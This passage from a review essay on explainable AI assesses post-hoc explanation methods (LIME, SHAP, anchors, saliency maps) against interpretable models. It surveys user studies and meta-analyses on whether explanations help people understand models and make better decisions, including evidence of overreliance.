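The fourth premise is weaker, because an incomplete statement can be entirely true. The refused applicant's anchor amounts to "the lender refuses everyone without low debt". This is true of every applicant without low debt, and its wording makes clear that it doesn't describe anyone else. Anyone with access to the model can test it on those applicants without needing a third model. The results on perfect anchors and nearest counterfactuals support this reply, since these partial statements are informative even about models that nobody could summarize.

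The reply doesn't work for every method. A list of feature weights doesn't state such limits, so its reader is in the position that the fourth premise describes. Afroogh and colleagues point out that surrogates also tend to be least accurate near the model's decision boundary, where cases are close and people most want an explanation. They also retell Rudin's example of a saliency method that produced almost the same map to explain why a photograph of a dog might show a husky and why it might show a flute. Even if both maps were faithful, neither would help a viewer understand why the network scored one label higher. The argument therefore works well against explanations with no stated limits, but not against a narrow claim that someone has checked.

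### Interpretable models as the alternative

Errors are easier to trace in an interpretable model. If a doctor finds an odd reason for a decision, the fault is in the model. With a post-hoc explanation, the fault could lie in the model, the explanation or the test of the explanation. Afroogh and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to finding errors. Whether people decide better with a transparent model is a separate question that only experiments can answer.

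The usual objection is that interpretable models predict less well. On the HELOC credit data, short rules lost only a few percentage points to a neural network. Krishna and colleagues also report the test accuracy of the models they trained for their study of disagreement:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 84% | 84% | 82% | 83% |
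| German Credit | 74% | 70% | 75% | 69% |

The simplest model matched the best one on the first dataset and was one point behind it on the second. These figures are only weak evidence, because the researchers didn't set out to measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. The German Credit test set has 200 applicants, so one percentage point is two people. The COMPAS models predict the COMPAS risk category rather than whether someone reoffended. A logistic regression with 20 features may also be hard for an applicant to follow. Still, for tables with a modest number of meaningful features, a lender that prefers a black box should have to show that the black box offers some benefit.

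Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but write that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable design. Post-hoc methods are then often the only tools for understanding what the model does. This justifies using and improving them, but it doesn't make their results more reliable. A lender whose model uses 23 features from a credit file could use an interpretable model instead, so this justification doesn't apply to it.

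Afroogh and colleagues would have experts in the field check and certify the outputs of models that nobody can interpret, instead of explaining those outputs to users. They compare this to acetaminophen, which doctors have prescribed for decades based on clinical tests, although its mechanism is not fully understood. Similar tests of a model could show a hospital or a regulator how often it is right, but they would not give a refused applicant the reason for her refusal, which European law entitles her to ask for.

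## What users with different knowledge understand

An applicant who is refused a loan can misread an accurate explanation of the decision. The lender can't detect this by examining the model or the explanation, only by testing what people understand. Guidotti and colleagues found almost no such tests in 2018. Researchers have run many since, but few of these tests compare people with different knowledge.

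### Measuring understanding

The most direct measure is a simulation test, in which a person predicts the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two versions. In a forward test, participants predict the output for a new case. In a counterfactual test, they see a case with its output and predict the output after a given change to the case. For the loan model, a forward question might be whether the lender approves someone with a steady income and low debt who has just moved (yes). A counterfactual question might be whether the lender would approve the refused applicant if she had just moved (no).

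People can pass a careless test without understanding anything. With the loan model, a participant who always answers "refuse" scores 75%. Hase and Bansal guarded against several other problems:

- A LIME explanation usually includes the predicted probability, so participants who see it next to the test case can read off the answer. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal explained one set of cases and asked about another.
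- Participants may predict the truth instead of the model's output, which works well if the model is usually right. Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them.
- People learn from examples even without explanations. Participants therefore made predictions before they saw any explanations, and again afterwards.
- If participants can skip questions, an explanation that covers very few cases looks better than it is. Participants had to answer every question.

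Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, express the benefit of an explanation method as a ratio:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

A utility of 1.2 means that people who trained with explanations made 20% more correct predictions than people who trained without them. Participants saw no explanations during the test, so they must have learned something that applied to new cases. Colin and colleagues used different people for each condition because someone who takes a test twice may improve through practice. Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design cannot fully rule out this practice effect.

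An easier method is self-report, in which researchers ask people how well they understand the model or how good the explanation is. Hase and Bansal, for example, also had participants rate on a seven-point scale whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

Self-reports and tests of understanding often give different results. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. It lists 22 that measured understanding by self-report and 25 that tested it, with nine in both groups. Explanations improved how well people thought they understood a model, but had mixed effects on how well they did in tests.

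*Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (Small, Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a questionnaire that measures comprehension, confidence and satisfaction separately. In its example, a lender tells an applicant that it rejected her request because of her income of €42,000. The questionnaire asks whether a monthly repayment of €400 would change the decision, and the answers include "can't say" and "don't know". The right answer is "can't say", because the explanation doesn't mention repayments. An applicant who is certain that a higher repayment would help has misunderstood the explanation, even if she found it easy to read.

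### The illusion of understanding

The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, and then to explain how these worked. After trying, people consistently lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion is stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts, such as the names of capitals, or procedures, such as baking. One cause is that people who can name the parts of a machine easily mistake this for knowing how the parts work together.

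A SHAP chart lists a model's input features and gives a number for each one's contribution to the score. Someone who studies a few charts from the loan model will see that a steady income and low debt both raise the score. The charts don't show that only applicants with both get a loan, but she may still feel that she knows how the lender decides.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) examines whether this happens with a realistic model. Participants played private lenders on an invented crowd-lending platform. A table listed 16 loan requests with their predicted risk of default and shaded every entry according to its Shapley value. The model was a random forest of 100 trees with seven features. Five features had two possible values, one had three and one had four, which makes 384 combinations, so participants saw at most about 4% of them. Forty people took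 part with a moderator and 107 crowd workers online.

Participants became less confident in their understanding after the researchers tested it. Chromik and colleagues conclude that non-technical users are prone to overestimating their understanding when they rely on Shapley explanations. This is good evidence against measuring understanding with a single rating right after people read an explanation. It is weaker evidence about SHAP in particular, because people also overestimate how well they understand everyday objects such as bicycles. A difficult test may also lower the confidence of someone who did understand.

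Hase and Bansal had participants rate explanations and make predictions about the same cases, which let them check directly whether the ratings were informative. On tabular data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.6 and 5.3 percentage points, so the true relationship could be slightly positive or zero. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on tabular data but by only one point on text, although it received the highest average rating of the five methods on both.

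### How often researchers test explanations on people

Published counts of user testing differ widely. The lowest comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research literature. Only 253 had a title or abstract with a phrase that suggested testing on people. They read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest had tested their method on people, which is 0.7% of all the papers.

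By contrast, Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, in which one in five of 300 conference papers evaluated a method with users. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found.

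| Count | Papers examined | How the researchers identified user studies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | Phrases in the title or abstract, then reading | 128 papers (0.7%) |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 | A language model answered questions about each paper | 11% |
| Pičulin and colleagues | 607 | They analysed only papers with user studies | No share |

Most of the difference probably comes from Suh and colleagues' search terms. A title or abstract had to contain a word such as "human" or "user", followed immediately or after one other word by a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list doesn't include "study" or "participants". The search would have missed Chromik and colleagues' paper, because its abstract mentions 40 participants and 107 crowd workers but has no matching phrase. Many papers also describe their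 user study only in the main text.

The total of 18,254 is also very broad. It includes papers that use explanation methods to make scientific discoveries. Suh and colleagues accept that these papers may not need to test whether other people understand the result. They argue that even if their search was off by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people. That is a fair defence of their general point, but 0.7% is best read as a minimum.

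The 11% is probably closer to the truth for machine-learning conferences, but it relies on answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 20 questions about each paper. They checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but 25 answers across 20 questions are too few to show much about its accuracy on the user-study question. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Even so, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches the model, which is about five times the share that tested explanations with people.

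Practitioners also rarely test explanations with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 12% had run a user study in the project they described. Yet 44% cited difficulty explaining results to end users, one of the two most common complaints.

Many of the existing tests are poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues examined did not report how many people took part. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an alternative that contained grammatical errors. Many recruited college students to evaluate tools for doctors, pilots or security experts. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers they examined had no baseline for comparison or no placebo explanation, and used participants and settings that bore little resemblance to real ones.

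Without a baseline, a useless explanation can look effective. In an experiment by Colin and colleagues, participants who had trained with one type of saliency map correctly predicted the model's output 79.5% of the time in the last round, compared with 78.6% for participants who had seen no maps.

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) surveyed experiments published up to May 2022 and found that most used simple models. Studies of non-experts were lacking for complex models, the models that most need post-hoc explanations.

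### LIME, anchors and examples

In one of the more careful experiments, Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates. They required at least one course in computer science or statistics because the explanations involved probabilities. The students made 2,166 predictions about neural networks. Some of the networks classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and others used personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

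Besides LIME and anchors, they tested two methods of their own. The "decision boundary" method shows the reader a series of small edits that ends with a different prediction, so it is a kind of counterfactual explanation. The prototype method shows a typical example that resembles the case. The students also tested a combination of all four methods. Before seeing any explanations, the students predicted the network's output correctly 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for personal data. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed afterwards.

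| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's improvement on personal data was statistically significant. Students who received all four explanations at once did no better on this data than before, perhaps because they had too much to read. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead of type of data, prototypes also had a significant effect, adding 9.5 points in counterfactual tests. But the prototypes were part of a separate network that used them to make its own predictions, so this result doesn't support post-hoc explanation.

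The margins of error were about 9 to 13 points, so the other methods may have helped too. On personal data, the effect of anchors could have been anywhere from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 14. But the two groupings produced 20 comparisons, so about one would have looked significant by chance even if no explanation had worked. LIME's result is encouraging, but someone would have to repeat it before a lender could rely on it.

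An explanation can be accurate and still not help. In one question, the network had rated a sentence about "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor for this prediction was the word "bittersweet". Participants had to predict the rating of a version with three words changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". The anchor applies only to sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it gave them no information about the new version. LIME gave weights to all three words, but the weights were too small to suggest a different rating. The network rated the new sentence as negative, which only 7 of 13 participants predicted.

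### Saliency maps

Colin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,150 crowd workers and six kinds of saliency map. Each participant went through three rounds of training with five images and the model's output for each, with or without maps, and then predicted the output for seven new images. There were three tasks:

- **Wolves and huskies:** The model had learned to recognise the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Participants had to notice this.
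- **Leaves:** The model distinguished two plant families that people cannot tell apart by the shape of the leaf. Participants had to find out which details it used.
- **Foxes:** The model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to predict its answers, half of which were wrong.

The table gives the utility of each kind of map, combined over the three rounds. A value of 1 means the maps made no difference, and an asterisk marks a significant improvement.

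| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The placebo was a map of the parts of the image that naturally attract the eye, computed without the model. It tested whether people pay more attention when they see any map. It made little difference, so the benefit of the real maps came from information about the model.

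In the wolf and husky task, participants who had seen only five images with Grad-CAM maps predicted the model's output correctly 78% of the time, compared with 56% for those who had seen the same images without maps. The leaf task is more relevant to differences in knowledge because the crowd workers were not botanists. Gradient maps still raised their first-round accuracy from 70% to 83%, which suggests that saliency maps can help people who know little about the subject.

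None of the maps helped users with the fox task. Colin and colleagues tested whether lower faithfulness or greater complexity of the maps explained this, and found that neither did. Their best explanation is that a map shows which part of an image influenced the model's output, but not which feature of that part mattered. The location is enough when the model relies on snow behind a husky, but not when it relies on a fox's ear. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike. However, they had only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

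The maps with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful in the two tasks where maps helped. A developer who chooses a method by its faithfulness score, as most researchers do, may therefore pick one that users learn little from. Faithfulness still matters, because a clear map of the wrong thing would mislead people, but a faithfulness test cannot replace a test with users.

### Charts that nobody can read

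Sometimes the reader's knowledge makes no difference because the chart is illegible. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) examined SHAP and LIME charts for models that detect offensive posts in Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, which run from right to left. The attributions were correct, but the standard software printed the words backwards. In Arabic, Persian and Urdu, it also separated letters that should join. A moderator would see a bar of the right length next to a word she could not read.

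Zia and Malik measured the problem by having text-recognition software read 200 chart labels in each language. The error rate is the number of characters someone would have to correct, divided by the length of the word, so 0 is perfect and a value near 1 means almost the whole word is wrong. The software also misreads some correctly printed words, so the last column gives its error rate on those for reference.

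| Language | Matplotlib 3.10.8 | Matplotlib 3.11.0 | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Persian | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hebrew | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Urdu | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Version 3.11.0 of Matplotlib, the software library that draws the charts, largely fixes the labels. It was released in June 2026, but many organizations still use older versions. Upgrading also creates a new problem for developers who had already reversed the words themselves to get around the fault. The new version reverses the words again without warning, which brings error rates back to between 0.82 and 0.98. The charts still run from left to right.

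Zia and Malik did not test human readers, who may recognise misprinted words that software cannot, especially in Hebrew, where the letters do not join. Still, Arabic, Urdu and Persian together have well over half a billion speakers, and a developer who tests explanations only in English would not notice the misprints.

### Comparing readers with different knowledge

Each of the experiments with LIME, SHAP and saliency maps involved one kind of reader. Hase and Bansal tested students with some quantitative training, Chromik and colleagues tested non-technical users, and Colin and colleagues did not take their participants' expertise in machine learning into account. These studies are good evidence that an explanation can be of little help to a particular group, but they don't show that knowledge makes the difference, because the methods, models and tasks also varied. For example, the students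 may have learned more from LIME than the crowd workers did from pictures of foxes only because the fox task was harder.

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) showed the same explanations to people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched videos of three robots fetching food for stranded space explorers across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots behaved identically but explained their actions differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another described its actions without giving reasons, and the third displayed only numbers. These numbers were Q-values, which estimate how useful each possible action would be, but participants were not told what they meant or which action each one belonged to.

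In *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021), participants with and without an AI background both put unwarranted faith in a robot's Q-values, and those with an AI background were more inclined to do so. They associated numbers with logical thinking, and they rated this robot as more intelligent even though they found it the hardest to understand. Many expected they could use the numbers later to diagnose faults or predict the robot's behaviour, although Q-values do not show why one action is better than another. Participants without an AI background thought the robot must be intelligent because they could not understand it.

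This study is the best evidence that readers' knowledge affects how they interpret an explanation, and it contradicts the assumption that technical training protects people from being misled. However, it measured impressions, such as how intelligent or understandable each robot seemed, and did not test whether participants could predict the robots' behaviour. Unlike a row of unlabelled numbers, a SHAP chart also names the feature each number belongs to. People may trust SHAP values for similar reasons, but this study cannot show that they do.

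Experts also have trouble with real explanation tools. Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists who used SHAP and interpretable additive models, which add up a separate effect for each feature. According to Chromik and colleagues' summary of the 2020 study, even data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. The study had no comparison group of lay people, so it doesn't show whether experts do better or worse than others. But it suggests that a lack of training isn't the only cause of misreadings, and the problem may extend to interpretable models.

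People with different training can also look for different things in the same number. Ehsan and colleagues cite a study of a company in which business analysts used a model's accuracy score to judge whether the model was good or bad, while data scientists used it to think about which kinds of error the model made. Neither reading is wrong, but the two groups could easily misunderstand each other when discussing the score.

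Users can know a subject well without knowing much about AI, or the reverse. A loan officer, for example, may know a great deal about debt and nothing about Shapley values. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that researchers should report participants' expertise in the subject, in AI and in data analysis separately. After reviewing 37 studies, they conclude that subject experts rely less on explanations of single predictions, because they can judge a case from the raw data, and care more about how the model works overall. If that is right, a loan officer would learn more from the rule "approve if income is steady and debt is low" than from a SHAP chart for each applicant.

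The evidence for this is thin, since Ziadeh and Knoche cite only one study. They also complain that researchers rarely test systems on their intended users. In their table, researchers did so for only 9 of the 24 tasks that involved systems without a chat interface. They suspect that such gaps partly explain why studies contradict each other. For example, some found that counterfactual explanations increased trust, while another found that they only made the task more tiring.

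Other personal characteristics may matter too. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites work in which gender and education affected which explanations people preferred and how much they trusted the system, although preference and trust are not measures of understanding.

Even a direct comparison of two groups can mislead if it has no baseline. Suppose researchers give loan officers and applicants the same SHAP charts and then ask both groups to predict the lender's decisions. These invented results show what could happen:

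| Group | Correct without charts | Correct with charts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| Applicants | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

The charts helped both groups equally, and the officers did better because they already knew how lenders decide. Someone who saw only the scores with charts would wrongly conclude that SHAP works for officers and fails applicants. To show that SHAP serves one group worse, researchers would need each group's scores with and without the charts, and the gains would have to differ. Hase and Bansal measured a baseline but studied only one group, and Ehsan and colleagues did not test prediction in either of their two groups.

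## Whether explanations improve decisions

A loan officer has to judge who will repay. An officer who can predict a lender's model perfectly can still approve the wrong applicants, because the model is sometimes wrong, so researchers have to test decisions directly to find out whether explanations improve them. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, point out that people rarely have to predict a model's output at work. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at predicting the model did not show whether explanations would help people with a real task.

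### What a fair test compares

A fair test compares people who work alone, people who see only the model's output, and people who see the output with an explanation. Many studies leave out the second group, so the improvement they attribute to the explanation may have come from the model's output. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than without either. None of them saw the model's output alone, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations helped.

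The model's accuracy on its own is also a useful comparison. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies of models that explained their predictions. In all eight, people with the model's help did no better than the model alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time without help and 74.6% with it, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time.

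Average accuracy can hide what an explanation does to people's judgement, so researchers should count the cases where the model is right and wrong separately. For a yes-or-no decision,

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

where p is the share of cases the model gets right, a is the share of right outputs that people accept, and r is the share of wrong outputs that they overrule. Suppose a lender's model is right about 80% of applicants. These invented figures show what an explanation might do:

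| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs overruled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 85% | 50% | 78% |
| Output and explanation | 90% | 30% | 78% |

Accuracy is the same with and without explanations, but officers who see explanations accept more of the model's outputs, including its mistakes. Researchers call accepting a wrong output overreliance. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same change in behaviour would raise accuracy from 81.5% to 84%, and the explanations would appear to help. The officers would still catch fewer mistakes than they would without explanations, and they could reach 90% by accepting every output.

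### Clear and opaque versions of one price model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight, choosing apartments for which both versions almost always predicted the same price.

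These experiments tested an interpretable model rather than a post-hoc explanation. They are still relevant because the weights described the model completely and faithfully, which a post-hoc explanation rarely does. If people can't use such a description to correct the model, a less complete or faithful one seems unlikely to help them more.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed its prices no more closely than other participants followed those of an opaque eight-feature model. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, since it was more accurate than they were.

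The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high because the bathrooms added $1.05 million to it. Participants who saw the weights could have noticed this, yet their estimates stayed closer to the model's price than those of participants who saw no weights. The model also overpriced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights made larger errors on it than those who used the model without seeing them, and participants with no model made the smallest errors.

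A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices had similar results. In a third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout, and that estimating first had drawn their attention back to it. They tested this on 800 more people by showing half of them a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but people who saw the warning corrected the model more, and the difference between the clear and opaque versions essentially disappeared.

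### Explanations that make people agree

Bansal and colleagues tested post-hoc explanations on 1,626 crowd workers. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They also paid a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews. The model scored 84%, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it.

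Everyone who had help saw the model's answer and its confidence. For the reviews, some also saw highlights on the short phrases that LIME had found most influential. LIME can't produce a useful explanation for a logic question, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments based on a preparation book. The results for beer reviews were:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
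| People with the model's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw LIME's highlights | 88% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, which had not happened in any of the eight earlier studies. The explanations contributed nothing measurable to this improvement. The results were the same for book reviews and logic questions, and when a person rather than LIME chose the highlights.

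Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the model's predicted answer raised people's accuracy when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the explanation lowered their accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by 5% on book reviews, perhaps because most people could see for themselves that the model had misjudged those reviews.

The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which showed evidence for only the predicted answer when the model's confidence was high and added evidence for the alternative when it was low. People then agreed with the model less often in the low-confidence cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the model helps only if the person can then find the right answer. On beer reviews, 70% of people shown the hand-picked adaptive highlights called the model's assistance useful, against 57%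 of those shown only its confidence, a difference that their accuracy does little to explain.

In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) asked 1,200 crowd workers, in six groups of 200, to tell three similar species of wild bee apart. Each person labelled ten photographs alone, ten with a model's help and ten more alone. The groups differed only in the help they got. The model's predictions made people more accurate, but the four groups with explanations did no better than the two without. People were also no more accurate in the last ten photographs than in the first ten, so they had not learned to recognise the bees from the explanations.

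The groups did differ in how often they repeated the model's mistakes:

| Help | Agreement with wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 47.3% |
| Prediction and confidence | 52.3% |
| Concepts, such as a type of texture (CoProNN) | 47.7% |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 45.3% |
| Similar training photographs (Gradient Similarity) | 63.0% |
| Similar training photographs (Representer Points) | 69.1% |

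Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage blind trust, but in their data only the similar photographs clearly did so, not the concept explanations. A layperson who sees three photographs of similar bees, all with the label the model chose, has a persuasive reason to agree.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan et al., 2020) compared people who worked alone, with a model's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation in the form of a simple rule, called an anchor. One task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Predictions tended to improve people's decisions, but there was no conclusive evidence that the explanations did. People could sometimes tell when the model was wrong, and the anchors did not significantly change this ability.

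### Fraud analysts

Crowd workers have little at stake and no training in the task, so their results may not apply to professionals. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional fraud analysts on real purchases from an online shop. The analysts first saw only the transaction data. The second stage added the score from the model the shop was using, and the third added an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models.

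The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they saw only the data. Seeing the model's score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy. The shop would have made fewer mistakes by showing its analysts only the data and paying for the extra time, but a comparison of explanations with the score alone would not have shown this.

Amarasinghe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on this experiment, thought its design too far from the analysts' real work. They tested the same three people again on new transactions and made several changes:

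- In the earlier experiment, half of the transactions were fraudulent. In the new one, 15% were, as in the shop's real cases.
- Analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work, instead of having to accept or reject it.
- Some explanations were placebos, with random or irrelevant content.
- The researchers measured lost revenue instead of counting every mistake equally.

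Their measure, percent dollar regret, is

PDR = (cost of wrong decisions) / (revenue if every decision were right)

Letting through a fraudulent purchase of value v costs α·v, where α covers the lost goods, bank fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking an honest customer costs (β + δ·λ)·v, where β is the chance of losing the sale, δ is the chance of losing the customer for good, and λ is what the customer would have spent later, as a multiple of v. Missing a $1,000 fraud lowers an analyst's accuracy by the same amount as missing a $20 fraud, but it costs fifty times as much.

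With these changes, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three methods improved analysts' performance. The earlier study had found an advantage over the score alone, but this one did not. Both studies had only three analysts, so neither can show how analysts in general would respond. But the same analysts using the same methods got different results when the conditions changed, which is a good reason to distrust a benefit found in a simplified task.

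The shop also sends its analysts the cases that are hardest to explain. Its software automatically approves purchases with a risk score below 500 out of 1,000 and rejects those above 617. Analysts see only the purchases in between, plus some that other rules flag. An explanation of a score in that middle range mostly shows why the model rated the purchase neither clearly safe nor clearly risky.

### Factory workers and radiologists

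The best evidence that explanations can help comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, workers at a Siemens factory did a copy of their normal job, inspecting 200 images of electronic products for defects such as missing or wrong components. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless product and a quality score from the model. In one of the two conditions, they also saw a heat map marking where the model had found a possible defect. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, again with either a score alone or a score and a heat map.

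The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defective items people catch and the share of faultless items they pass.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
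| Right outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers improved on every measure with the maps. They accepted more of the model's right answers and caught more of its mistakes, so the maps did not simply make them more trusting. Nearly three quarters of the workers with maps outperformed the model alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers took about five seconds per image with or without the maps.

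The radiologists, by contrast, found no more lesions with the maps than without them, but they correctly cleared more of the healthy X-rays. That share rose from about 68% to 77%, as calculated from the balanced accuracy figures. This is a real benefit, because a false alarm can lead to further tests. But they overruled fewer of the model's wrong answers, so their gain came from agreeing with it more often. The model alone found only 71.4% of the lesions, so a hospital would have to make sure that radiologists using the maps did not start to miss the same lesions as the model.

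Neither experiment included people working without the model, so they don't show whether the model itself helped. This matters especially for the radiologists, given what happened to the fraud analysts when they saw a score. The scores were identical in both conditions, so the experiments do isolate the effect of adding the heat map. But there was no placebo map, so part of that effect could have come from having something extra to look at.

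Explanations also helped people detect deceptive text. All three kinds reliably improved decisions in an experiment that *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses. This is weaker evidence of better judgement than the factory results, because when people barely do better than guessing, almost anything that makes them follow a good model will raise their accuracy. In the two studies of fake hotel reviews that Bansal and colleagues list, people alone were right 51% and 55% of the time, and the models about 87%.

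### What the meta-analyses compare

A meta-analysis pools many experiments. Because the experiments use different tasks and scales, the researchers convert each result to a standardized difference, usually Hedges' g:

g = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

with a small correction for experiments that have few participants. A value of 0.5 would lift an average person to about the 69th percentile of the comparison group, and a value of 0.09 to about the 54th.

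*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27. Both papers made two comparisons, and the answer to whether explanations improve decisions depends almost entirely on which comparison is used.

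| Meta-analysis | Output and explanation against no help | Output and explanation against output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. People are clearly more accurate with help from a model that gives explanations than with no help, but most of the improvement comes from the model itself. The explanations add little on average and possibly nothing.

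Haag's small positive result depends partly on weak studies. He rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear methods of assigning people to groups. The effect of explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. These results therefore don't support surveys that recommend counterfactual explanations for lay users, although Haag looked only at classification tasks and not at whether people learn what to change.

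The two meta-analyses also define explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence score as an explanation in several experiments, including that of Bansal and colleagues, while Haag counts it as part of the model's output. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task who saw a confidence score but no highlights are therefore in the explanation group under Schemmer and colleagues' classification and in the comparison group without explanations under Haag's.

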